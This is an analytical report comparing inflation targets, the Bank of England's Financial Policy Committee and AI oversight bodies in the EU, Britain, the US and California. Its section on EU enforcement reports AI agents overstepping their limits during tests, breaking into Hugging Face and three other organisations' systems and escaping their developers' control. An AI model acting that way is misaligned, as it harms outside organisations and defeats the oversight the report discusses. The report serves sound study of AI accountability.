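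Two features of the study limit what we can learn from it about high inflation. In the rich countries, much of the time off target came between 2012 and 2016, when inflation was too low, and forecasters may react differently to inflation of 7%. The test also measures only changes in forecasts, not their level, so a forecaster who always expects 2.9% in a country with a range of 1 to 3% would get a perfect score. This is a real possibility, since New Zealanders in the 1990s treated the top of their range as the target, and Brazilian inflation has lately stayed in the upper half of its band or above it.

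Studies of long-run expectations reach different results. *Anchoring of Inflation Expectations* (Grosse-Steffen, 2021) examined how widely forecasts were spread around the target in 29 countries. It found that a numerical target in itself did no better than a stated definition of price stability. A single number to refer to did help, whether it was a point target or a point inside a band, while plain ranges did worse. An earlier version, *Anchoring of long-term inflation expectations*, concluded that forecasters read ranges and bands as zones in which policy is less active, the misunderstanding that the Banque de France described.

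Both results can be true. Under a range, forecasts for next year may hold steady through a shock while long-run forecasts scatter across the interval. Long-run forecasts cluster around a point target, but forecasts for next year follow inflation when the bank keeps missing it. A band around a point does well on disagreement and on long-run expectations, but it does hardly better than a plain point on Ehrmann's main test, and he concludes that no form consistently beats the others. An earlier study, from 2003, found no clear differences.

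### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Ehrmann's data end just before the largest test that inflation targets have faced. The table groups economies by the form of their target in 2022 and gives each one's highest yearly rate of consumer price inflation during that test. The Swedish figure is for the index that Sweden's central bank targets, which leaves out the effect of changes in mortgage rates. The American figure is for the consumer price index, which rose faster than the index the Fed uses.

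| Form of target | Peak inflation |
|---|---|
| Point | Japan 4.3%, South Korea 6.3%, Norway 7.5%, United States 9.1%, euro area 10.6% |
| Point with a band or stated margin | Sweden 10.2%, United Kingdom 11.1%, Brazil 12.1%, Czech Republic 18.0%, Poland 18.4% |
| Range | New Zealand 7.3%, Australia 7.8%, South Africa 7.8%, Canada 8.1% |

Countries with ranges did well and countries with bands did badly, but the difference may partly reflect energy prices. Four of the five countries with bands are in Europe, where the price of natural gas rose most after Russia invaded Ukraine, and none of the four with ranges is. Poland and the Czech Republic had relied heavily on Russian energy. The Czech central bank began to raise interest rates in June 2021, nine months before the Fed, but Czech inflation still reached twice the American peak.

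Peak inflation is therefore a poor measure of how well a target worked, and the form of the target explains little that geography does not. This agrees with Lipińska and colleagues' finding that central banks raised rates at similar times whatever their mandates. Ehrmann's results suggest looking for the difference in expectations instead, and in how quickly they settled once inflation fell. That comparison is harder to make fairly because governments shielded households from energy prices to different degrees, which affected both what people paid and what they expected.

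The episode also revived the case for wider targets. The Roosevelt Institute's *A New Framework for Targeting Inflation* (2022) proposed that the Fed replace its 2% target with a range of 2 to 3.5%. It argued that a range would let inflation settle at a moderate level without a recession, and that countries with ceilings of 3 or 4% had generally had stable inflation. The second claim fits the record before 2021. The timing is a problem because inflation was then far above the proposed ceiling, and a bank that widens its target during a miss leads people to expect that it may do so again. Expectations stayed stable when New Zealand widened its range after the breaches of 1995 and 1996, but those were a few tenths of a point, and American inflation in 2022 was several points too high.

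### The energy shock of 2026

The war in the Middle East raised fuel prices in all these countries at about the same time, but similar overshoots had very different consequences under each country's rules. Inflation of 3.3% in Britain required a letter, while 4.2% in the United States required nothing. In New Zealand, a forecast of 4.2% was not in itself a breach, and in Brazil, inflation of 4.72% only started a count of months above the band.

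It is too early to say which of these arrangements worked best, and British inflation may not yet have peaked. Any difference in results would also be hard to attribute to the arrangements, because Brazil entered the shock with an interest rate of about 14 or 15%, while the United States and Britain had rates below 4%.

South Africa allows a comparison within one country, because it moved from a target range to a point target. The range was 3 to 6% from 2000, and the central bank had for some years emphasised the middle, 4.5%. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would aim for the bottom of the range. The finance minister, Enoch Godongwana, who has the final say on the target, said he had not yet agreed to a change. In November he adopted a target of 3% with a tolerance of one percentage point either side.

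South Africa's new target avoids one of the problems in Ball and Sheridan's data. The government adopted it when inflation was already about 3.5%, not at the end of a bad spell, so regression to the mean would make the new target look less effective. But the government changed two things at once, lowering the goal by 1.5 points and replacing a range with a point and a band. If expectations fall, nobody will be able to tell which change caused it. The war also followed within months, and South Africa imports most of its oil. It will be worth watching whether South Africans come to expect inflation of 3%, or 4%, the new ceiling.

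### Five national systems compared

The countries in the preceding sections differ in much more than the form of the target. The table shows New Zealand's original system, which had the harshest sanction.

| | Who sets the number | Limit | What counts as a breach | Consequence | Protection from dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 1990–96 | Finance minister and governor, by agreement | 0 to 2% | Inflation outside the range, apart from listed shocks | Review by the bank's directors, possible dismissal | Weak by design: the minister could dismiss for inadequate performance |
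| United Kingdom | Chancellor, every year | 2%, with a margin of 1 point | Any monthly figure more than 1 point away | Public letter, repeated after three months | Eight-year term; removal only on grounds such as incapacity or unfitness |
| Brazil, since 2025 | National Monetary Council, where the government has two of three votes | 3%, with a margin of 1.5 points | Six months in a row outside the band | Public letter with a deadline that the bank chooses | Four-year term; removal for poor performance needs a Senate majority |
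| Turkey, since 2018 | Central bank with the government | 5%, with a margin of 2 points | Missing the target, or being likely to | Public letter | Almost none: the president appoints and removes |
| United States | The Fed itself | 2%, with no margin | Not defined | None specific; testimony to Congress twice a year | 14-year terms for governors; removal only for cause |

Comparisons across countries provide some evidence about which form of inflation target works better. Dozens of countries have had a target, several have switched from one form to another, and monthly surveys of forecasters cover many of these countries. But the best estimates disagree, and they concern inflation expectations more than inflation itself. Whether to have a target at all is harder to study, because few countries with good policy still lack one.

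The other columns cannot be analysed this way. There are five countries and five features, and hardly two countries are alike in any column, so almost any explanation will fit the results. Countries also adopt features in combination. New Zealand introduced its range, its contract with the governor and the threat of dismissal together, so its low inflation in the 1990s does not show which of them mattered. Brazil's move to the six-month count in 2025 is more informative because the target and the band stayed the same, but it is a single case.

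The law is also a poor guide to how well central bankers are protected from dismissal. A ranking based on statutes would have rated Turkey's central bank as better protected than Brazil's from 2001 to 2018.

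## The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee: a mandate without a number

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which Parliament set up after the banking crisis of 2008, tries to stop the financial system from failing as a whole. No monthly figure measures its success, and failures on that scale are rare, so a long quiet period is weak evidence that the committee is doing well. Suppose that Britain would have a banking crisis in one year out of 25 with a useless committee, and in one year out of 50 with an excellent one. The chance of having no crisis in the 13 or so years since the committee received its legal powers would be about 59% with the useless committee and 77% with the excellent one. The Monetary Policy Committee, by contrast, has had to answer for more than 350 monthly inflation figures since 1997.

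### An objective in words

Under the Bank of England Act, the Financial Policy Committee's first objective is to help the Bank protect and enhance the stability of the UK financial system. Subject to that, it must support the government's economic policy, as the rate-setters must. HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026) notes that the Act does not authorise the committee to do anything it believes would probably do significant harm to the financial sector's capacity to contribute to growth in the medium or long term.

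These limits resemble the two ends of an interval in models of delegation, because the committee may neither neglect stability nor pursue it regardless of the consequences. But both limits are stated in words, and the committee itself judges where they lie. Nathanaël Benjamin, who sits on the committee, described the Bank's two goals in *It's all about the role of money*. He defined monetary stability as inflation of 2% and financial stability as a system resilient enough to absorb shocks and keep providing vital services, but he gave no figure for how large a shock the system should survive.

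The committee has thirteen members, according to ABC Money's *Bank of England reappoints Nathanaël Benjamin to Financial Policy Committee* (2026). Six are Bank officials, including the Governor, and five are external members with experience of finance. The other two are the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial markets and how firms treat their customers, and a non-voting Treasury official. The committee usually meets four times a year and publishes a record of each meeting. Members try to reach a consensus and vote only if they fail, so the public learns much less about their individual views than about those of the rate-setters.

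The committee can give binding directions to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, for example on how much capital banks must have. It can also make recommendations to the PRA and the FCA, which must follow them or explain why not. In 2014 it recommended that loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income should make up no more than 15% of new mortgages, and both regulators adopted the limit. The regulators are unlikely to refuse a recommendation, because the heads of both sit on the committee and the Governor chairs both it and the PRA's governing committee. The requirement to comply or explain therefore does more to coordinate the regulators than to check them.

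The Chancellor's yearly remit to the committee works similarly. Unlike the inflation target, its recommendations are not binding, but the committee must say how it will act on each one or explain why it will not. Rachel Reeves sent her recommendations on 14 November 2024, and Bailey replied on 18 December in *Response from the Financial Policy Committee* (Bailey, 2024). The following year his reply took 23 days (Bailey, 2025). He began both letters by welcoming the recommendations. In the second, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE response to HMT's remit and recommendations for 2025/26*, he confirmed that the committee shared the government's aim of supporting sustainable growth, and cited the latest stress test as evidence that British banks had enough capital.

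The Chancellor and the Governor must also meet after each Financial Stability Report, which the committee publishes twice a year. The meeting could be a useful check if the public heard about it in time. Reeves and Bailey discussed the December 2025 report on 26 February 2026, but the Treasury did not publish the minutes (HM Treasury, *Meeting minutes*, 2026) until 16 July, after the next report had come out.

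### What stands in for a target

Since the committee cannot aim for a measured level of stability, it aims for resilience, mainly by making sure banks have enough capital. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators compare it with a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones.

One part of the capital requirement, the countercyclical capital buffer, changes with conditions. Banks build it up in ordinary times, and the committee can release it in a downturn so that they do not have to cut lending. Its neutral level, for times when risks are neither unusually low nor unusually high, is about 2% of risk-weighted assets. Unlike the inflation target, this figure is a setting for a tool, much like an interest rate. The committee sets it directly and so cannot miss it, and a 2% buffer does not prove that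 the system is safe.

The committee publishes the indicators it watches when setting the buffer, such as household debt, the growth of credit and the price of risky loans. The nearest thing to a rule among them is an international guide based on the credit gap, the difference between a country's ratio of credit to GDP and that ratio's long-run trend. With the gap in percentage points, the guide is

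buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8

for gaps between 2 and 10 points. Below 2 points it gives zero, and above 10 points it stays at 2.5%. A gap of 6 points would therefore imply a buffer of 1.25%.

The committee must consider this guide but does not have to follow it. In the decade after 2008, British credit was far below its trend, so the guide gave a buffer of zero, but the committee raised the buffer to 1% by November 2018. It argued that the boom before the crisis had pushed up the trend and made ordinary borrowing look low. The argument is convincing, but the decision shows how little the guide constrains the committee.

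Stress tests come closer to a measured result. The Bank invents a severe recession, estimates with the banks how much they would lose, and compares the lowest capital ratio each would reach with a pass mark announced in advance. A bank with £14 billion of capital and £100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 14%. If it loses £4 billion in the recession while its assets become riskier, raising the risk-weighted total to £110 billion, its ratio falls to 9.1%. It passes if the mark is 7%, but needs a plan to raise capital if the mark is 10%. In the first test, in 2014, the mark was 4.5%. The Co-operative Bank's ratio fell to −2.6%, and the PRA made it revise its plans.

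A test result can embarrass a bank, and it gives Parliament something specific to ask about. But the Bank of England chooses both the simulated recession and the pass mark, just as New Zealand's central bank once chose which price rises to leave out of its own inflation measure. How much a good result tells us also depends on the scenario. On 28 March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed in the United States and Credit Suisse was rescued in Switzerland, Sir Paul Tucker, a former Deputy Governor, told the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee (2023) that central banks should have spent the previous year testing for a credit crunch and sharp rises in interest rates. He said this would have been much more useful than a test about climate change. The complaint is only partly fair to the Bank of England, which had announced a test six months earlier in which its interest rate rose to 6%,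 but did not publish the results until July 2023.

### Releasing the buffer in March 2020

The committee's response to the Covid pandemic shows how it can account for its decisions without having a numerical target. In December 2019 it had raised the neutral level of the buffer from 1% to 2%. The buffer in force was still 1%, and banks had a year to build up the rest.

On 11 March 2020, twelve days before the first national lockdown, the committee cut the countercyclical capital buffer to zero with immediate effect and cancelled its planned increase. Figures for credit and debt arrive months late and would have shown an economy in normal health, so the committee acted on the spread of the virus, the fall in financial markets, and the likelihood that sound businesses would soon run short of cash.

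The cut allows the same capital to support more lending. A bank with £11 billion of capital can have up to £100 billion of risk-weighted assets if its requirement is 11%, and up to £110 billion if it is 10%. The committee estimated that across all banks the release could support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses, thirteen times their net lending to businesses in 2019. It also promised to leave the buffer at zero for at least a year. Since banks normally get twelve months' notice of an increase, they knew they would not need a higher buffer before March 2022. The buffer returned to 1% in December 2022 and rose to 2% in July 2023.

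The effect of the release is hard to determine. Lending to businesses jumped that spring, but the government began guaranteeing loans within two weeks of the release, and banks may hesitate to use capital they expect to need again. The £190 billion figure was a ceiling that assumed banks would use all the released capital.

Outsiders could judge whether the committee had kept to its published policy. It had said it would build a buffer in ordinary times and release it under stress, and it released the buffer quickly, giving a reason, an estimate and a date. But a release in a pandemic is easier to check than a decision to leave the buffer alone during a boom, and boom-time decisions matter more for preventing a crisis.

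### The Lords evidence of 2023

The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee, which counted the Bank's 31 considerations, also heard criticism of how the Financial Policy Committee's mandate had grown. David Aikman of King's College London called the 2% inflation target "crystal clear" but said the objective of protecting the financial sector's resilience was "open to interpretation" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 7 March 2023). He thought this vagueness made additions to the secondary objective more dangerous. Chancellors had given secondary objectives far more weight since the first remit in 2013, he said, and these could distract the Financial Policy Committee from stability. After looking through the Commons Treasury Committee's questions, he concluded that Parliament had not scrutinised the changes enough.

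Frederic Malherbe of University College London feared that the additions would lead the committee to put too much weight on the short term if it had to take account of the government's new priorities every year. He thought governments were tempted to encourage too much credit, much as they are tempted to allow too much inflation. More lending raises GDP now, while the losses from bad loans come years later.

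Excessive lending is harder to blame on a government than high inflation, because the damage from weak bank capital may not appear for twenty years, and by then it will be difficult to trace to a particular remit.

The witnesses did not claim that this had already happened. Aikman said the additions had not compromised the Bank's policies so far, and Malherbe thought independence was working well overall. Sir John Vickers, a former chief economist of the Bank, pointed out on 28 March that there were only ten years of financial policy to judge, against 25 of monetary policy. He suggested a committee's remit should be no longer than Crick and Watson's paper on the structure of DNA, which has fewer than 900 words. A shorter remit would make a Chancellor choose between priorities, but stability would still be just as hard to measure.

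### Growth and bank capital in the 2026 remit

Later remits moved further in the direction that worried Aikman. In *Recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee*, Reeves told the committee in 2024 to look for ways finance could contribute more to growth without undermining stability. John Healey began his letter of 28 October 2026 with growth and international competitiveness before turning to the risks in financial markets. He wanted the committee to "target improving access to home ownership" without endangering stability, and to consider how its limit on large mortgages could help.

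Healey pressed hardest on bank capital. In December 2025 the committee had lowered its benchmark for Tier 1 capital, a measure slightly broader than shareholders' money, from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to 13%. Addleshaw Goddard's *Bank Of England Published Financial Stability Report* (2026) lists the committee's reasons, including stronger balance sheets, better measurement of risk, and the reduced importance of some banks to the financial system. The committee kept two percentage points in the benchmark to cover remaining gaps in measurement. Healey told it to deliver its reforms "as quickly as possible" and said he expected further proposals, especially on overlapping requirements for lending within Britain.

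The proposals, which came four weeks later, would reduce the capital that large banks need in normal times by about half a percentage point, as Takvim's *İngiltere Merkez Bankasından yapay zeka uyarısı! Küresel risk artıyor* (2026) reports. For the big banks that lend mainly in Britain, the requirement would fall from 13.6% to 13%. But the committee refused to go beyond its review. It warned that lower requirements than these would leave banks less able to absorb shocks and put long-term growth at risk, according to Sözcü's *İngiltere Merkez Bankası'ndan piyasalara uyarı geldi* (2026). The committee was using the government's growth objective to defend its own primary objective, financial stability.

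Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee would have proposed the same cuts without Healey's letter. The review was already under way, and the new requirements are close to the benchmark it had chosen before he wrote. But the committee proposed them on the same day that it described a growing risk of several parts of the financial system coming under stress at once. It also left the countercyclical buffer at 2%, the level for ordinary risks. The committee can answer that the buffer mainly covers lending in Britain, where it judged households and businesses resilient overall, but its mandate would also have allowed a higher buffer.

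Healey kept the order of the two objectives. According to Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026), he recommended that the committee manage conflicts between them openly and, wherever practicable, support new measures with figures for their effects, including the cost to businesses. Asking for figures is reasonable, but it may favour inaction, because the cost of extra capital is much easier to estimate than the benefit of preventing a crisis.

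### Frontier AI

Healey also asked the committee to consider the risks from frontier (the most capable) AI models and from AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. He asked it to consider the risks from borrowing to fund AI investment and from many financial firms depending on the same outside suppliers.

The committee had started on this before he asked. In April 2026 it concluded that financial firms were not yet using AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that this was changing quickly. It asked the Bank and the FCA to study agents that act in payments and markets (The Corporate Law Journal, *FPC's April Warning*). By its June meeting it had concluded that rapid advances in frontier AI had increased the risks to financial stability (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026*, 2026). Neither step required a new law or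 a new remit, because a mandate to protect the financial system covers dangers its drafters did not foresee. A numerical target for, say, bank lending would not have covered this one.

The committee addressed much of the October remit in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, although its formal replies in the previous two years came in the second half of December. It said that AI agents and open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, had become notably more sophisticated, and that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, alone or in groups. It judged that cyberattacks and technical failures had become a more prominent threat to financial stability, and that common technologies and suppliers were tying financial firms more closely together. It also warned that the financing of AI was increasingly complex, circular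 and opaque, so that losses in one place could spread more easily. Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reported that the largest builders of data centres were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026.

The committee can test banks against a collapse in the value of AI companies much as it tests them against a recession. Cyber risk is harder to express as a capital ratio, because extra capital does not restart a payment system. The committee uses a time limit for cyber risk instead, and wants vital payments to go through by the end of the day they are due, even after a serious disruption. This gives firms a standard for recovery, but it does not estimate how likely an AI agent is to cause the disruption.

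The committee's powers are also limited to the financial system. It can direct the PRA and recommend action to the FCA, but it cannot order an AI developer to test a model or delay its release. At the press conference for the November report, Bailey called for more international cooperation, especially with China, on testing new models before and after release.

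## What AI safety bodies may decide today, and what limits them

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the European Union's executive, has been able to make an AI developer open a model to testing, ask it to withdraw the model from the European market, and fine it for refusing. The British and American government institutes that test AI models have no such powers and depend on the developers' cooperation. California regulates the people who audit AI systems but lets developers decide whether to have an audit.

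| | Who sets the goal | What it may decide alone | What triggers action | Whom it answers to | Who can remove its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission and its AI Office | EU governments and the European Parliament, in the AI Act | Information requests, model evaluations, restrictions, fines | Gaps in a company's answers, a suspected breach, an alert from scientific advisers | EU courts, European Parliament | Parliament can remove the whole Commission, which runs the Office |
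| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers | What to test, if the developer agrees | Its own priorities and developers' consent | The technology secretary, who answers to Parliament | The government department it belongs to |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The commerce secretary | What to test, if the developer agrees | Its own priorities and developers' consent | The commerce secretary | The administration |
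| California's Government Operations Agency | The state legislature | Which auditors to register and which verifiers to designate | An application | The governor and the legislature | The governor |

### The powers of the European AI Office

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act gives no figure for how much risk is acceptable.

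The law firm Orrick (2024) explains that the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and acts through its AI Office. The Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and every reference to the Office in the Act means the Commission.

The European Commission describes informal talks with developers as its "first tool of choice", and says it may use its formal powers when talks are not enough. The mildest of these powers is a request for information under *Article 91*, which the developer must answer. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

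Under *Article 92*, the Office may evaluate the model if the information it has is not enough to judge whether the developer has complied. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult the AI Board, where national governments are represented, but does not need the Board's consent.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. The Commission can demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have, including access to the model's weights, the numbers produced in training that determine how the model behaves. It can make the developer switch off logging so that the developer cannot see which tests the evaluators ran. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with any developer over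 at least the previous 12 months.

This deals directly with private information because the Commission can in principle look for itself, though it still needs people who can interpret what they find.

*Article 93* lets the Commission request three kinds of measures "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with the general duties on documentation, copyright and legal representation
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk
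- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model

Oddly, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can ask for better safeguards, while the article sets no separate condition for asking a developer to take the model off the market. But EU courts require measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would have trouble justifying a withdrawal without strong evidence.

Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses a request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of €30 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €900 million. The Commission must take account of how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so the penalty can fit the offence, unlike New Zealand's threat of dismissal.

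### What constrains the Commission

The Commission has wide discretion over whether to act and which measure to choose, but must follow a detailed procedure. It can impose a fine only if the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It must send the developer its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, and give the developer's outside lawyers and experts access to the file. It normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, although its investigative steps restart this period, up to ten years in total.

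Under *Recital 169* of the Act, the Court of Justice of the European Union may also review all of the Commission's decisions, and it can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Courts are better placed to check whether the Commission followed its procedure and had evidence for its findings than to say how much risk Europeans should accept, which the Act leaves largely to the Commission.

Before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It needs only preliminary evidence, but the evidence must be of a breach of the Act, so it could not use this power against a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule. A developer could also argue that the Commission has given itself a power that lawmakers did not grant, because the power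 appears in the Commission's July regulation and not in Articles 91 to 93 or 101 of the Act.

The Commission is better protected from national governments than from other political pressures. Its members serve five-year terms and may not take instructions from any government. The European Parliament can remove them only as a group, by two-thirds of the votes cast, though the Commission's president can make an individual member resign. But the AI Act does not give the head of the AI Office a fixed term or make the Office independent of the commissioners.

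Those commissioners also run the EU's trade policy, so they may have to weigh a decision about an AI developer against a trade negotiation, which a rate-setter at the Bank of England does not have to do. The largest AI developers are American, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that cases against the two companies could increase tension with the United States, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

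### What the Commission has enforced since August

The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had stayed out of the informal talks. In the other, the Commission asked developers about security, outside evaluation, and how they monitor models after release.

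Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, notes that the Commission titled its requests "Simple request for information". The label is unfortunate because, according to Mondaq, a company does not have to answer a "simple" request elsewhere in the Act, whereas under Article 91 developers of general-purpose models "shall supply" the information.

The harder cases concern AI agents that attacked outside organisations during tests. In July about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had got into the systems of three organisations. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission sent both companies further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there were, which models were involved, and which incidents happened in Europe.

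Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had filed the incident reports the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked complete information. It had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

In the models of delegation, the agent always knows the relevant facts, so the models do not cover cases where the developer does not know them either. In those cases, a duty to report would reveal only what the developer happens to notice, and the Commission would have to do its own testing to learn more.

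The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December, with a possible delay until January. The Commission had fined nobody, and a spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

Whether it can fine anybody over these incidents is uncertain:

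- The Act exempts some research and development that takes place before a model goes on sale. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether it covers the incidents. The Commission's likely answer, according to Bloomberg's sources, is that the companies failed to assess risks during their internal research.
- The attack on Hugging Face happened before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, although developers' duties had applied since August 2025.
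- For models already on sale before August 2025, full enforcement begins only in August 2027, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* points out.

The research exemption matters most for the future. If it excluded laboratory tests from the Act, the Commission could act against a dangerous model on the market but not against one that escaped before release. Article 55 supports the Commission's authority over such tests, because it requires developers to address systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling it.

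If proceedings open in January, about six months will have passed since the attack on Hugging Face, and the developers will then have the right to see the findings and respond. That pace is reasonable for deciding on a fine, but to stop a model that is doing damage, the Commission would have to rely on interim measures, which it has not yet tried.

Since 2 December, the AI Office has also helped to enforce an EU ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of turnover, more than twice the maximum for a developer that neglects a systemic risk.

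### The British and American testing institutes

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and said at the time that it was not a regulator. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no Act of Parliament created it. It tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot compel access or delay a release.

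Ministers can therefore change the institute's goal without asking Parliament. In February 2025 they gave it its present name and said it would concentrate on serious security risks and no longer look at bias or freedom of speech. That may have been sensible, but a Chancellor could not have dropped the Bank of England's main goal by press release, because that goal is written into law.

The American counterpart has a similar history. The Commerce Department created its AI Safety Institute under President Biden, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards and does not regulate. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He asked it to make voluntary agreements with developers and to evaluate AI abilities that could threaten national security.

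Voluntary testing can still be useful. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and that it had fixed them within one business day. The developer wanted the flaws fixed as much as the testers did. Cooperation is less dependable when test results give reason to delay a profitable product, because the company can ignore them or decline to take part next time.

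Staff at both institutes have plenty of freedom to choose tests and interpret results, but the developer makes the main decision, which is whether to release the model. Neither institute therefore fits well on the scale from fixed rules to free discretion. In the terms Debelle and Fischer used for central banks, the institutes have neither goal independence nor control of the main instrument.

### The White House accord

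The federal government has also tried a voluntary agreement with the companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name somebody to oversee the accord and called it morally binding, but it has no legal force.

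Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the executives' meeting with Trump as an endorsement of self-regulation over government oversight. An outside auditor could make the accord more than self-regulation, if companies have to give auditors real access and act on what they report. But a company that breaks its promises risks only its reputation and the president's displeasure. Trump could also dismiss his overseer at any time, so the accord's force would depend heavily on what he wants from the companies at the time.

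### California's rules for auditors

California has chosen to regulate AI auditors before requiring audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from carrying out the audits the law covers. SB 813 lets the agency designate independent verification organisations, a voluntary status with stricter requirements.

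Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that auditors may not assess their own earlier work or have an interest likely to impair their objectivity. Nor may they assign anybody to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, held major responsibility at the company for what the audit covers. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

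The laws do not require any developer to be audited. Companies may still want an audit because it can help reduce their legal liability for harm. But they also have a reason to look for a lenient auditor, and the rules on independence do not remove an auditor's wish to please a paying client.

The audits cover whether a company has the internal controls, processes or systems that state law requires. An earlier Californian law, SB 53, requires large developers of the most advanced models to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. An auditor checking compliance with SB 53 would therefore largely be comparing a company's conduct with its own promises. The Federal Reserve also chose its own target, but anyone can compare that target with published inflation, whereas a safety framework may contain promises too vague for an auditor to tell whether the company has broken them.

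An earlier version of SB 813 was more ambitious. A California State Assembly analysis of that version describes an Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission and a definition of audits that included assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted laws instead give the work to the Government Operations Agency, whose head the governor appoints and can dismiss at will.

California's arrangement is the closest of these to a fixed rule. The law sets who may audit and on what conditions, and leaves the agency little to decide about AI itself. On 18 September, Newsom ordered the agency to meet some of SB 813's deadlines about a year early. He also asked experts to advise on stronger measures, such as placing verifiers inside AI companies and creating a government-checked "kill switch" to shut a model down. But Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor can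 withdraw the order.

### Who has to explain what

None of the bodies described here has to write anything like the Bank of England's open letter, partly because none has a target that others could see it miss. The duties that do exist concern particular decisions.

The Commission has the strongest duties to explain its decisions. The EU's treaties require it to give reasons for its legal acts, and it must tell a developer why it wants access to a model. If it opens proceedings and finds no grounds for a fine, it must issue a decision closing the case. If the case began with a complaint from a company that builds on the model, it must hear that company first. But these duties mostly start when the Commission acts. Articles 91 to 93 do not require it to tell the public why it decided not to evaluate or restrict a model, though wrongly leaving a model alone may be the most serious mistake for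 a body that exists to prevent disasters.

The British and American institutes have no statutory duty to explain why they tested one model and not another, or to report what a developer did with their findings. A parliamentary committee can ask the minister, but only if it already knows there is an issue to raise.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. From 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. Legislators will be able to see from the summary whether incidents are becoming more common, but not which company was responsible or whether a state agency could have prevented any of the incidents.

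As adopted, the AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 how well the AI Office works and whether it has enough powers, and to report the result to the European Parliament and national governments. This evaluation will be the nearest thing to a general account of performance. Since the Office is part of the Commission, the Commission will be judging itself, as the Federal Reserve did when it reviewed its strategy in 2025.

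## Which central bank features could work for an AI safety body

The bodies that oversee AI in Brussels, London, Washington and Sacramento have no target that outsiders could see them miss, and few people have proposed giving them one. Few published proposals borrow from central banking, and the two main ones take central banks' independence or their cooperation in a crisis but leave out the inflation target and the duty to explain a miss.

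### What the proposals borrow

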